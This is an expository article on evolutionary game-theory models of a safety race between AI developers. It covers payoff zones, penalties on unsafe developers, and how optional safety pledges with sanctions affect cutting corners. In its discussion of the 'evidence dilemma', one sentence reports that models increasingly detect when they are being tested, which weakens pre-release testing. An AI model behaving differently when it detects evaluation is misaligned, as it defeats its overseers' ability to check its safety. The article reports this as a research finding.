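# Voluntary safety pledges among competing AI developers: evolutionary models and the record of real commitments

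## A simple model of a race between AI developers

A voluntary safety pledge is an AI developer's promise to take precautions that no law requires, such as testing a system before release or holding back a model that fails its tests. Some pledges only state an intention, while others are binding and carry a penalty for breaking them. Pledges matter most where developers compete, because precautions take time and money, and a rival that skips them may finish first.

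People in the industry describe the problem in similar terms. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competition pressures each company and each country not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), distinguished the steps that one company can take alone from limits on the pace of progress, which need coordination across the industry. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was outlining legislation for frontier developers and further voluntary steps by Anthropic. Economists have also studied the problem, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-maximizing firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

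The recurring questions are whether rivals who each gain by cutting corners can commit beforehand not to and, if they can, whether that works better than a rule for everyone.

One body of work approaches both questions through evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population whose members copy whoever does well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled a race between AI developers. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simplified the model's payoffs and added the option of a pledge. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested versions of the race with people, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) did so with language models. The effect of a pledge in the model depends on the race's payoffs without one.

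### The race and its payoffs

Two developers compete for a commanding position in some field of AI. In each round of the race, each developer chooses either SAFE (following the safety precautions) or UNSAFE (ignoring them). SAFE costs c per round and moves the developer forward at speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at speed s, which is greater than 1. A safe developer needs W rounds on average to finish, and an unsafe one needs only W/s. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize, B. If both finish together, they split it.

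The developers also earn money during the race from their existing products. This market is worth b per round, and they divide it in proportion to their speeds. Two developers moving at the same speed get half each. If one is faster, it gets s/(s+1) of the market and the slower one gets 1/(s+1).

Ignoring safety lets a developer move faster but exposes it to a disaster risk, p_r, which is the probability that a developer that ignores safety throughout the race loses everything it gained there. The risk is proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, so a developer that cuts corners half the time runs half the risk, and one that is always safe runs none. The 2019 version also included a chance in each round that others would discover an unsafe developer's shortcuts, in which case it would earn nothing for that round. The 2021 version omits this because the remaining quantities explain the results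 well enough in a short race.

Han and colleagues use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. These values are illustrative, not measured. They give the following payoffs for a single round, before including the prize and the risk of disaster.

| Developer | Rival | Payoff per round | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | b/2 − c | 1 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | b/(s+1) − c | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | sb/(s+1) | 2.4 |
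| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | b/2 | 2 |

Within a round, then, UNSAFE earns a higher payoff than SAFE whatever the rival does. But these payoffs are tiny compared with the prize, which averages 100 per round over the 100 rounds a safe developer needs to finish. This form of the model covers only races short enough for the prize to outweigh the income earned along the way.

The analysis can start by comparing a developer that is always safe with one that is always unsafe. The model measures success as the average payoff per round. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and split the prize, taking 5,000 each, or 50 a round. With the round payoff of 1, each averages 51. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses the race and earns only its income of 0.6 a round. The unsafe developer wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, or 150 a round, and earns another 2.4 a round. Its average payoff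 is therefore 152.4 times 1 − p_r, the chance that no disaster wipes it out. Two unsafe developers also finish in about 67 rounds. Each takes 5,000, or 75 a round, and earns another 2 a round, for an average of 77 times 1 − p_r.

| Developer against rival | Average payoff per round | With these numbers | p_r = 0.2 | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
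| Safe against unsafe | b/(s+1) − c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against safe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s+1)) | 152.4(1 − p_r) | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + b/2) | 77(1 − p_r) | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

The second row makes the strong assumption that the prize disappears if the unsafe developer meets with disaster. A safe developer therefore gets 0.6 against an unsafe rival, however likely a disaster is. This is reasonable if a disaster would close the market to everybody. If the safe developer could instead finish the race and collect the prize, then at p_r = 0.6 it would win a prize worth 100 a round six times in ten. It would average about 60, which is more than it could get by racing unsafely itself. Developing safely would then be the better response to an unsafe rival, and the model's results would be much less gloomy at the higher levels of risk.

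### How a strategy spreads by imitation

Predicting behaviour from the payoffs in the table requires an assumption about how players choose. Classical game theory assumes that players reason flawlessly about each other's reasoning. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call this assumption often unrealistic, since it can lead to an endless regress in which A thinks about B thinking about A. The evolutionary approach assumes only that players notice who is doing better and tend to copy them.

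In the race model there is a population of Z developers, usually 100. Any two of them may find themselves in a race, and each developer's success is its average payoff across the possible opponents. At every step chance picks one developer, A, and another, B, for A to compare itself with. If their payoffs are f_A and f_B, then A adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

This is the Fermi rule, named after a formula in statistical physics. The intensity of selection, β, sets how closely imitation follows success. At β = 0, the developer has a 50% chance of copying the other, regardless of how well either performs. At very high values, it almost always copies a better performer and almost never a worse one, even when the gap is small. At values in between, developers usually copy success but sometimes make mistakes.

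In a large population that is half safe and half unsafe, with p_r = 0.6, a safe developer meets each type equally often. It earns 51 against a safe developer and 0.6 against an unsafe one, for an average of 25.8. An unsafe developer averages 45.9. With β = 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one has about an 88 per cent chance of switching, while the chance of the reverse switch is about 12 per cent. Over many such comparisons, the population moves towards uniform unsafe development, although everyone would earn more if all were safe.

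Imitation alone changes nothing once every developer uses the same strategy, so the model also lets developers occasionally change strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume these changes are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so the population never contains more than two strategies at once.

A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it will take over the whole population, starting from a single newcomer. If the newcomer's strategy has the same payoff as everyone else's, this is 1/Z, or one per cent in a population of 100. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, by Traulsen and colleagues, gives an exact formula under the Fermi rule for any population size and intensity of selection. For the race at p_r = 0.6 with β = 0.1, the formula gives one unsafe developer among 99 safe ones about a 65 per cent chance of converting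 them all, while one safe developer among 99 unsafe ones has practically no chance.

The fixation probabilities for every pair of strategies determine how often the population moves from one uniform state to another, and therefore what share of the time it spends in each over the long run. These shares are called the stationary distribution. A frequency of 90 per cent for unsafe development means that the population spends 90 per cent of the time with every developer unsafe, not that nine in ten developers are cutting corners at any given moment.

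For two strategies there is a shortcut. Write π(A,B) for what strategy A earns against strategy B. In a large population, an A newcomer is likelier to take over from B than a B newcomer is to take over from A whenever

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B).

Strategy A is then risk-dominant over B. The inequality compares how the two strategies do against an even mix of both, which is the calculation above with 25.8 and 45.9, but with both sides doubled. It shows which strategy imitation tends to favor, but not how strongly. It needs only four payoffs and no simulation, so it can give the exact penalty or cost at which the risk-dominant strategy changes.

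The evolutionary method assumes many similar developers that learn from one another's results. Frontier AI has only a few companies, and they plan ahead, so the method suits some uses of the model better than others.

### Three zones of risk

The possible levels of risk fall into zones, depending on what would be best for the developers jointly and what imitation leads them to do.

For the joint interest, compare a safe pair with an unsafe pair. Safety is better when 51 exceeds 77(1 − p_r), that is, when the disaster risk is above 0.34. Because the prize is so much larger than b and c, one can drop the income terms and get a general rule. The condition B/2W > (1 − p_r)sB/2W reduces to

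p_r > 1 − 1/s,

which is 0.33 for s = 1.5.

This boundary depends on measuring success per round. If no disaster strikes, a pair of safe developers and a pair of unsafe ones each share a prize of 10,000. The unsafe pair wins it in two thirds of the time, so its average prize per round is 1.5 times as large. Averaging per round is right if the developers can put the time saved to equally profitable use. If only the lump sum matters, unsafe development has almost no joint advantage even at zero risk, and the case for it at low risk no longer holds.

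To find what imitation selects, use risk dominance. Always-safe earns 51 + 0.6 = 51.6 across the two kinds of opponent, and always-unsafe earns 152.4 + 77 = 229.4, times 1 − p_r. Safety is risk-dominant once p_r passes about 0.78. Leaving out the small terms again, B/2W has to exceed (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/2W), which reduces to

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The factor of three arises because an unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

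Zone III, which Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, lies below p_r = 0.33. At p_r = 0.2, an unsafe pair averages 61.6 each and a safe pair 51, so imitation leads developers to unsafe development, which also gives them the higher joint payoff. Han and colleagues also let a disaster strike the other participants in the race and found the same boundaries, but the payoffs cover only developers and leave out customers and bystanders.

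Zone I, the compliance zone, begins at p_r = 0.78. At p_r = 0.9, a safe developer's payoff is 51 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets 15.2 and 7.7 respectively. Safe development can therefore spread without outside help, but only if enough developers are already safe. A developer surrounded by unsafe rivals does better by being unsafe too. Once roughly 17 per cent of the population is safe, however, safe developers meet each other often enough to do better on average, and the others imitate them.

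Zone II, the dilemma zone, lies between the two boundaries. Developers there would all gain from safety, but imitation leads them away from it. At p_r = 0.6, two safe developers average 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones average 30.8. But a developer that races unsafely can get 61.0 instead of 51 if it expects its rival to be safe, and 30.8 instead of 0.6 if it expects its rival to be unsafe. Both therefore race unsafely, and each gets about 20 less per round than if both had been safe. The standard name for this pattern is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if neither did. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) used the term in reporting on the employees' statement.

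The label fits only the lower part of the zone. An unsafe developer stops gaining at a safe rival's expense when 152.4(1 − p_r) falls below 51, which happens at a disaster risk of about 0.67, or 1 − 1/(2s) in general. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer would choose to be safe if it could be sure its rival was safe too. But it cannot be sure, and a wrong guess greatly reduces its payoff. At p_r = 0.7, safety has the higher average payoff only if more than about 81 per cent of the population is already safe. Developers in the upper part of the zone therefore mostly need grounds to trust their rivals, but in the lower part even a developer that trusts its rival needs a reason not to cheat.

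The speed advantage moves both boundaries of the dilemma zone (zone II). With s = 3 the zone runs from 0.67 to 0.89, half as wide as with s = 1.5, because very fast unsafe development benefits developers jointly over a much larger range of risks. As s approaches 1, the zone stretches from almost zero to about 0.67. Developers then cut corners even when the risk is high and doing so saves hardly any time, because the slightest lead wins the entire prize. Within the model, there is a case for intervening only in zone II, which grows in races with more than two developers.

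Han and colleagues included a strategy that starts safe and then copies whatever the rival did in the previous round. Such a strategy can sustain cooperation in many repeated games, but here it left both boundaries where they were. The copier falls behind in the first round and, although it races just as fast from then on, never catches up, so the developer that was unsafe from the start wins the prize. Retaliation raises the copier's average payoff from 0.6 to about 2 a round and barely reduces the winner's. To keep developers safe in the dilemma zone, something has to slow the unsafe developer down or take away part of what it wins.

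## Why punishing every unsafe developer can do harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled a race in which unsafe developers are penalised whether or not they have promised to be safe. Their results are the benchmark that a voluntary pledge has to beat. They found that a strong penalty that takes little to impose makes developers safe in the dilemma zone (zone II). It also causes what they call over-regulation, by suppressing fast development in zone III, where fast development gives developers the higher joint payoff.

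### How a penalty changes the race

The penalty comes from a new kind of developer, the punisher, which always develops safely. If its rival was unsafe in the previous round, the punisher lowers the rival's speed by s_β and its own by s_α. These reductions stay constant during the race and do not build up. In practice, a company might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it.

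After the first round, the punisher moves at speed 1 − s_α and its unsafe rival at s − s_β. The table compares several penalties, using the same numbers as before. The last column gives the disaster risk above which punishers are risk-dominant over unsafe developers.

| Penalty | s_α | s_β | Speeds afterwards (punisher, rival) | Winner | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1.5 | Unsafe developer, after 67 rounds | 0.78 |
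| Costly | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0.5 | Unsafe developer, after 198 rounds | 0.62 |
| Very costly | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 and 0 | Nobody | 0.35 |
| Cheap and strong | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 and 0.5 | Punisher, after 142 rounds | None: holds at any risk |

With the costly penalty in the second row, the punisher comes to a standstill and the unsafe developer still wins. But the race now takes about three times as long, so the winner's average payoff, before allowing for disaster, drops from 152.4 per round to 54.5. This is enough to bring safety to the upper part of zone II. Between about 0.34 and 0.62, developers still race unsafely although all of them would gain from safety. If s_α and s_β are equal and smaller than s, and one leaves out the small income terms, the threshold is

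p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r),

where r is the number of rounds that the unsafe developer needs against a punisher. (The published formula has 2Wr, which is a misprint.) The longer the penalty draws out the race, the lower the threshold.

The very costly penalty stops the unsafe developer and makes the punisher lose progress, so neither finishes. It makes developers act safely in almost all of zone II but has little effect in zone III. In most social dilemmas, punishment promotes cooperation only if the punisher loses much less than the punished. Han and colleagues found that a race is different, because even a penalty that sets the punisher back severely works if it stops the unsafe developer from winning. But a real company would have to give up its own chance of winning to impose such a penalty.

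Punishment does harm in zone III when it hurts the punisher little and its rival a lot. The punisher then overtakes an unsafe rival and collects the whole prize, averaging about 71.5 per round, while the rival gets less than 2. At p_r = 0.6, this raises each developer's payoff from 30.8 to 51. At p_r = 0.2, a punisher still does better than an unsafe developer would against either kind of opponent. It earns about 71.5 instead of 61.6 against an unsafe rival, and 51 instead of less than 2 against another punisher. Punishers therefore spread, and once they take over, everyone earns 51 instead of 61.6.

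Unsafe development does not vanish. When nobody is unsafe, punishers earn the same as safe developers that do not punish, so the population can drift towards the non-punishers. Unsafe developers then displace them, and punishers displace the unsafe developers. But the drift is slow compared with the other two steps. At p_r = 0.2 and β = 1, the payoffs imply that the population is unsafe only about one per cent of the time.

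A public body could impose the penalty instead. In their paper on pledges, Han and colleagues modelled an outside institution that slows unsafe developers without burdening safe ones, and again found over-regulation in zone III. Halving the penalty from 1 to 0.5 reduced over-regulation there but left more unsafe development in zone II, so changing the strength of a uniform penalty reduces one problem while worsening the other.

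### What a regulator would have to know

A regulator that knew the speed advantage, s, and the disaster risk, p_r, could work out which zone a race was in and apply the penalty only in zone II. It would also need s to set the size of the penalty. A slowdown of 1 would leave a developer with s = 1.5 slower than its safe rivals, but a developer with s = 3 would still be faster than them, at speed 2. In the second case, safety would be risk-dominant only when p_r is above 0.83, although developers would jointly gain from it above 0.67.

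Early in a technology's life, nobody knows these numbers. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is well developed and widely used, by which time it is hard to control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested.

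In the race model, the risk p_r is fixed, and developers and regulators cannot investigate it. In reality, policy affects how much anyone learns about it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that insisting on evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to collect. A regulator could first require tests and incident reports, then decide on penalties later.

When a regulator does not know the risk, whether it should punish unsafe developers or leave them alone depends heavily on how much time their shortcuts save. Suppose it considers every value of p_r from 0 to 1 equally likely, and has to choose between no penalty and one that makes every developer safe. With s = 1.5, developers average 51 per round under the penalty and about 48 without it. With s = 3, they average 51 under the penalty and about 81 without it. Han and colleagues do not make this comparison, but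 it follows from the race's payoffs. These averages leave out the effects on anyone outside the race.

Han and colleagues suggest rewards when the risk is unknown. In their model, a rewarding developer gives up some of its own speed to speed up a safe rival. Rewards never suppressed fast development in zone III. In zone II, penalties worked at least as well as rewards, except where rewarding slowed the giver a lot but sped up the rival much more. For example, giving up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a safe rival's lowers the threshold against unsafe developers from 0.78 to 0.44. But rewarding developers remain rare because those that accept rewards without giving any do better. For technologies known early to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products, Han and colleagues recommend strong penalties.

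### Innovation and small firms

Han and colleagues also cite arguments from outside the model that strict rules can discourage investment in new directions and delay useful products. They add that heavy regulation makes it harder for start-ups to enter the market and so helps a few large companies dominate it. These concerns are reasonable, since a legal department or a testing programme takes up a much larger share of a small firm's budget. But the race model cannot measure this effect, because all its developers have the same resources and safety costs.

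Legislators can also aim a rule at large developers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, note that the EU's AI Act distinguishes between kinds of developer by the amount of computation, and that California's failed bill SB 1047 referred to the money invested. In their model, one company builds a general-purpose system, a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both.

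A low minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation. The general-purpose company knows that the specialist must reach the minimum anyway, so it spends less on safety itself. Stricter minimums for both companies, if suitably set, can make the product safer and leave both better off, because each can then rely on the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues study a supply chain rather than a race, so their result does not refute the finding about zone III, but it does show that the burden on small firms depends on a rule's design as well as its strictness.

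Developers in the race can also be too cautious. In Han and colleagues' original model, when the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more, developers may choose safety even though taking risks would give them a higher joint payoff. Closer monitoring then lowers their joint payoff further. This is a second reason not to assume that more enforcement is always better, though, like the first, it is based only on the developers' payoffs.

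### Who bears the harm

In the basic model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the risk from AI, unlike that from climate change, falls more on "individual developers or users" than on everyone collectively. But users are among the people the model's payoffs leave out.

When Han and colleagues tested a disaster that also strikes the safe rival, the zones did not move, because that rival has already lost the prize and has only its small income left to lose. At p_r = 0.6, its average payoff falls from 0.6 per round to 0.24 at worst, a negligible loss beside a prize worth 100 per round. The boundary of zone III cannot move, because it comes from comparing two safe developers with two unsafe ones, and neither pair includes a safe developer with an unsafe rival. The test therefore does not measure harm to the public.

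There is good reason to think that harm to people outside AI companies matters. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists harms that these companies impose on others, including environmental damage and biased decisions in hiring, lending and health care. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues, including Han, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds of questionnaires. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers and governance bodies most responsible for reducing the risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competitive races between developers or states would cause catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates are opinions rather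 than measured frequencies, but they are hard to reconcile with a model in which only the careless developer loses.

Harm to outsiders is easy to add to the payoffs. The calculation that follows is an extension of the published model, not a result from it. Let D be the harm that one unsafe developer's disaster does to people outside the race, measured in the same units as the prize, B. Leave out b and c, which are small. A safe pair earns B/2W each per round and harms nobody. A developer in an unsafe pair earns (1 − p_r)sB/2W per round. It also does an expected harm of p_r·D over a race of W/s rounds, or p_r·sD/W per round. Unsafe development is therefore better for society only if

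(1 − p_r)sB/2W − p_r·sD/W > B/2W.

Multiplying both sides by 2W and collecting the terms in p_r gives

p_r < (1 − 1/s) · B/(B + 2D).

With D = 0, this is the old boundary of zone III. The table shows how fast it falls as the harm grows.

| Harm to outsiders from one developer's disaster | Boundary with s = 1.5 | Boundary with s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Half the prize | 0.17 | 0.33 |
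| Equal to the prize | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Five times the prize | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The harm does not change how developers behave, because it falls on others. With s = 1.5, they still race unsafely up to a risk (p_r) of 0.78. If the harm D equals the prize B, society would therefore gain from intervention at risks between 0.11 and 0.78. Without the harm, that range would start at 0.33. At p_r = 0.2, each developer in an unsafe pair earns 60 per round from the prize but does an expected harm of 30 to others. Its net value to society is 30, compared with 50 for a safe developer, so the penalty that counted as over-regulation when the harm was left out now benefits society.

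Outsiders may also benefit when a developer succeeds, and Han and colleagues are right to worry about losing those benefits. Suppose the public gains as much from a finished system as its developers do, and loses that gain in a disaster. The prize is then worth twice as much to society, and with D = B the boundary rises from 0.11 to 0.17. The boundary cannot rise above 0.33, however large the public benefit, because a disaster destroys that benefit too.

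Whether a penalty is over-regulation thus depends on who bears the harm. If a product's failure would hurt mainly its maker, D is close to zero and the warning about zone III applies in full. But if a system's failure could harm the public by as much as the prize is worth, a penalty at risks between 0.11 and 0.33 leaves society better off, even though it lowers the developers' joint payoff. The same calculation applies to a voluntary pledge, which a developer is free to refuse and then race unsafely without penalty.

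## How an optional safety pledge changes the race

When a pledge is optional, only developers that have agreed to it can face the penalty. Han and colleagues added an optional pledge to the race between two developers so that a regulator could avoid over-regulation without estimating the disaster risk (p_r) and the speed advantage (s).

### The offer, the race and the sanction

Before the race, each developer decides whether to accept a pledge to act SAFE in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both accept. If either refuses, both are free to act UNSAFE.

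The race then runs as before. If a pledge is in force and one developer acts UNSAFE, a sanction lowers that developer's speed by s_β from the next round onwards. In the peer version, the developer that kept its word imposes the sanction and loses s_α of its own speed. In the institutional version, an outside body such as the European Union or the United Nations imposes it, and the developer that kept its word loses no speed. A pledge can also reduce each signer's payoff by ε per round, but the calculations here set ε to zero unless stated otherwise.

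Han and colleagues considered five strategies.

| Strategy | Signs? | If a pledge is in force | If there is no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | Yes | SAFE, and punishes a cheat | UNSAFE |
| Non-punishing signer | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| Cheating signer | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Open risk-taker | No | Does not arise | UNSAFE |
| Unpledged safe developer | No | Does not arise | SAFE |

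The model leaves out some other combinations, such as a developer that signs the pledge, breaks it, and punishes others that do the same. This developer would earn the same as an ordinary cheat against everyone else and less against its own kind, so the strategy would not last.

Most of the payoffs are the same as in the original race, but when a punishing signer meets a cheat, they come from the formulas in Han and colleagues' paper on incentives. The next table shows the average payoff per round for the developer in each row against each rival, with p_r = 0.6 and a sanction that sets the punisher back only a little (s_α = 0.3, s_β = 1).

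| Developer | Punishing signer | Non-punishing signer | Cheating signer | Open risk-taker | Unpledged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | 51 | 51 | 71.5 | 30.8 | 61.0 |
| Non-punishing signer | 51 | 51 | 0.6 | 30.8 | 61.0 |
| Cheating signer | 1.7 | 61.0 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 61.0 |
| Open risk-taker | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 61.0 |
| Unpledged safe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 51 |

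### Why refusing the pledge brings no advantage

In the original race, a developer that always acted SAFE lost the whole prize to an unsafe rival. A signer avoids this because its promise is conditional, and it acts UNSAFE too if the rival refuses to sign. The two then finish together, and each averages 77(1 − p_r) per round. The rival would have earned the same against another open risk-taker, so it cannot exploit a developer that would have preferred safety.

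Suppose that a share x of the population are honest signers and the rest are open risk-takers. In a large population their average payoffs are

signer: 51x + 77(1 − p_r)(1 − x)

open risk-taker: 77(1 − p_r).

The difference lies only in what signers earn from one another. They do better whenever

51 > 77(1 − p_r),

which means p_r above 0.34, the boundary between zones III and II. Developers therefore sign when safety is in their joint interest and refuse when it is not. If s rises to 3, the point at which they start signing moves to 0.67 by itself, and nobody has to revise a rule.

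The condition no longer depends on the share x, so signers need no critical mass. Without a pledge, at p_r = 0.7, safety could spread only if more than about 81 per cent of developers were already safe. A lone signer among open risk-takers does as well as they do, and two signers can earn more from each other. At p_r = 0.6 and β = 1, one signer among 99 open risk-takers has about a 26 per cent chance of converting them all, while one open risk-taker among 99 signers has practically no chance of doing the same.

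These results depend on signers racing unsafely when a rival refuses the pledge. If they stayed SAFE, an open risk-taker would again win the whole prize, and safety would be risk-dominant only when p_r is above 0.78, as in a race with no pledge. The threat to race unsafely is credible because, at p_r = 0.6, a signer facing an unsafe rival gets 30.8 by carrying it out and 0.6 by staying safe. But the payoffs omit the added risk to the public, which faces two unsafe developers instead of one when a safety-minded developer responds to a refusal by cutting corners.

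The developers' joint interest also differs from society's. If one developer's disaster does as much harm to outsiders as the prize is worth, society gains from safety at any risk above 0.11, but developers have no reason to sign below 0.34. A free pledge has no effect between those two levels. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey of models of societies that include AI, argues that many of the most severe risks may fall first on AI's developers and immediate users. That would narrow the gap only to the extent that developers themselves are harmed, since they ignore their users' losses when deciding whether to sign.

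With an optional pledge, the regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk, p_r, but the developers still do. They may know more about their own systems, but they also have reasons to be optimistic. In the model, developers copy strategies according to payoffs that already average over disasters, whereas companies in a single race have to guess the risk. If the true risk is 0.6 and they believe it is 0.2, they will refuse a pledge that would have benefited them all.

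### Cheats and free-riders

A pledge without a sanction does almost nothing for safety in most of the dilemma zone (zone II). Two signers face the same race as they would without the pledge, so a signer gains by cheating an honest one whenever the risk (p_r) is below about 0.67. At p_r = 0.6, a cheat who appears among non-punishing signers almost always takes over the population. The population then drifts slowly from cheating to open risk-taking, which has the same payoff when nobody keeps a pledge. Honest signers can replace the open risk-takers, but cheats soon replace the honest signers. With β = 1, the payoffs imply that developers are unsafe about 99 per cent of the time.

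The sanction has to make cheating a losing strategy, and punishing signers can do this even when punishing sets them back heavily. At p_r = 0.6, a punished cheat averages 1.7 per round with s_α = 0.3 and 21.8 with s_α = 1, compared with the 51 it would have earned by keeping its promise. A single cheat therefore cannot invade a population of only punishing signers, unless s_α = 1 and the disaster risk is below about 0.06.

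A population of punishing signers does not last. As long as nobody cheats, punishing and non-punishing signers behave identically and earn 51 each, so random copying can replace one with the other. Han and colleagues call the non-punishing signer a second-order free-rider, because it benefits when others deter cheats but never gives up any of its own payoff to deter them. Once non-punishing signers have taken over, nothing deters cheats.

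Once cheating has become normal, much depends on how much sanctioning hurts the punisher. With s_α = 0.3, punishing signers return quickly, because a punisher averages 71.5 against a cheat, while two cheats average only 30.8 each. With s_α = 1, a punisher averages −1.0 against a cheat, so punishers cannot spread. Cheating then persists until the population drifts into open risk-taking, which signers can displace. An effective sanction therefore has to deter the occasional cheat and also let honest developers recover after cheating has become normal.

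### Results with sanctions by rivals

Han and colleagues compared the pledge with a penalty on every unsafe developer, using the same values of s_α and s_β. They interpret this penalty as a compulsory pledge, in which every developer has in effect promised to be safe. The following percentages are calculated from the payoffs with β = 1 and a free pledge.

| Disaster risk | Cost of punishing (s_α) | Time unsafe, penalty for all | Time unsafe, penalty only for signers that cheat |
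|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (zone III) | 0.3 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.2 (zone III) | 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.6 (zone II) | 0.3 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.6 (zone II) | 1 | almost 100% | 67% |
| 0.9 (zone I) | 0.3 or 1 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

In zone III, the pledge matters most when punishing others sets the punisher back only a little. If developers can then refuse the pledge, those who openly take risks displace the signers, and the over-regulation that a uniform penalty causes disappears. When punishing sets the punisher back a lot, developers are unsafe whether or not they can refuse the pledge, because the penalty is too weak to stop them.

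At p_r = 0.6 the pattern reverses. A strong penalty that sets the punisher back only slightly already makes nearly everyone safe, so the option to refuse adds nothing. When punishing sets the punisher back a lot, the uniform penalty fails almost completely, while the pledge makes developers safe about a third of the time. The improvement comes from the conditional threat, because signers can displace open risk-takers by matching their speed, without punishing anyone.

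Han and colleagues report that punishing signers dominate the lower part of zone II under both sanctions, with some cheats present when punishment is inefficient. The stated payoffs are less favourable to the inefficient sanction if the pledge is free, giving cheats about 65 per cent of the time at p_r = 0.6 and punishing signers about 33 per cent. The difference may come from the agreement cost, ε, which is not given in the parameter lists beside the results. Even a cost of 0.1 per round would raise the punishing signers' share to almost 80 per cent, because cheats would incur it for agreements that neither side keeps, putting them at a disadvantage to open risk-takers.

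The general pattern holds over a wide range of sanctions. Han and colleagues varied s_α and s_β together and found no over-regulation in zone III when developers could refuse the pledge. At p_r = 0.6, the pledge reduced unsafe development for most combinations of s_α and s_β. At p_r = 0.75 and 0.9, safe development was dominant with or without the pledge. In a short summary of the work, *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, Han, Santos and colleagues also compared the arrangements across different speed advantages, and again found that the pledge greatly reduced unsafe development in zone II and left zone III unchanged.

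The results above use an intensity of selection (β) of 1. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with β = 0.1 and β = 10, as expected, because the condition for signers to beat open risk-takers does not contain β. However, β does affect how readily a population changes. At p_r = 0.6, the chance that one signer converts 99 open risk-takers is about 10 per cent with β = 0.1, 26 per cent with β = 1 and 47 per cent with β = 10. It can never exceed 50 per cent, because a lone signer has nobody to sign with and is as likely to disappear as to gain a second signer.

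### Sanctions by an institution

In the version where an institution does the punishing, honest signers can't free-ride on other signers' efforts to punish, and Han and colleagues leave out the punishing signer. The institution acts only if both developers have signed. It slows any signer that acts UNSAFE but does not punish open risk-takers.

With a sanction of 1, a cheat moves at speed 0.5 from the second round while its honest rival continues at speed 1. The honest signer wins and averages about 102 per round, while the cheat gets about 1.3, according to the formulas for a punished pair. Two cheats also do badly, because the institution slows both. Cheating therefore fails at every level of risk, and developers are left to choose between signing honestly and refusing to sign. They act safely almost all the time when the risk is above 0.34 and unsafely almost all the time when it is below,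 which is in their joint interest in both cases.

Han and colleagues also tried a sanction of 0.5 and found more unsafe development in zone II, though the pledge still did better there than the same penalty imposed on everyone. The payoffs suggest that this sanction starts too late to erase the cheat's lead. It reduces the cheat's speed from 1.5 to exactly 1, the same as its honest rival's, but only from the second round, when the cheat is already half a step ahead. The cheat keeps this lead and, because the winner takes everything, collects the whole prize. It averages about 102.5(1 − p_r), which is more than the 51 it would earn honestly whenever the risk p_r is below 0.50.

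When p_r is between 0.34 and 0.50, developers would therefore be better off as a group if they kept the pledge, but this sanction is too weak to prevent cheating. At p_r = 0.4, cheats displace honest signers, open risk-takers displace cheats, and honest signers then slowly displace open risk-takers. Developers are unsafe nearly 90 per cent of the time. At p_r = 0.6, the sanction is strong enough that almost everyone keeps the pledge.

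More generally, as long as a sanctioned cheat still wins the race, it gains by cheating unless

p_r > 1 − 1/(2(s − s_β)).

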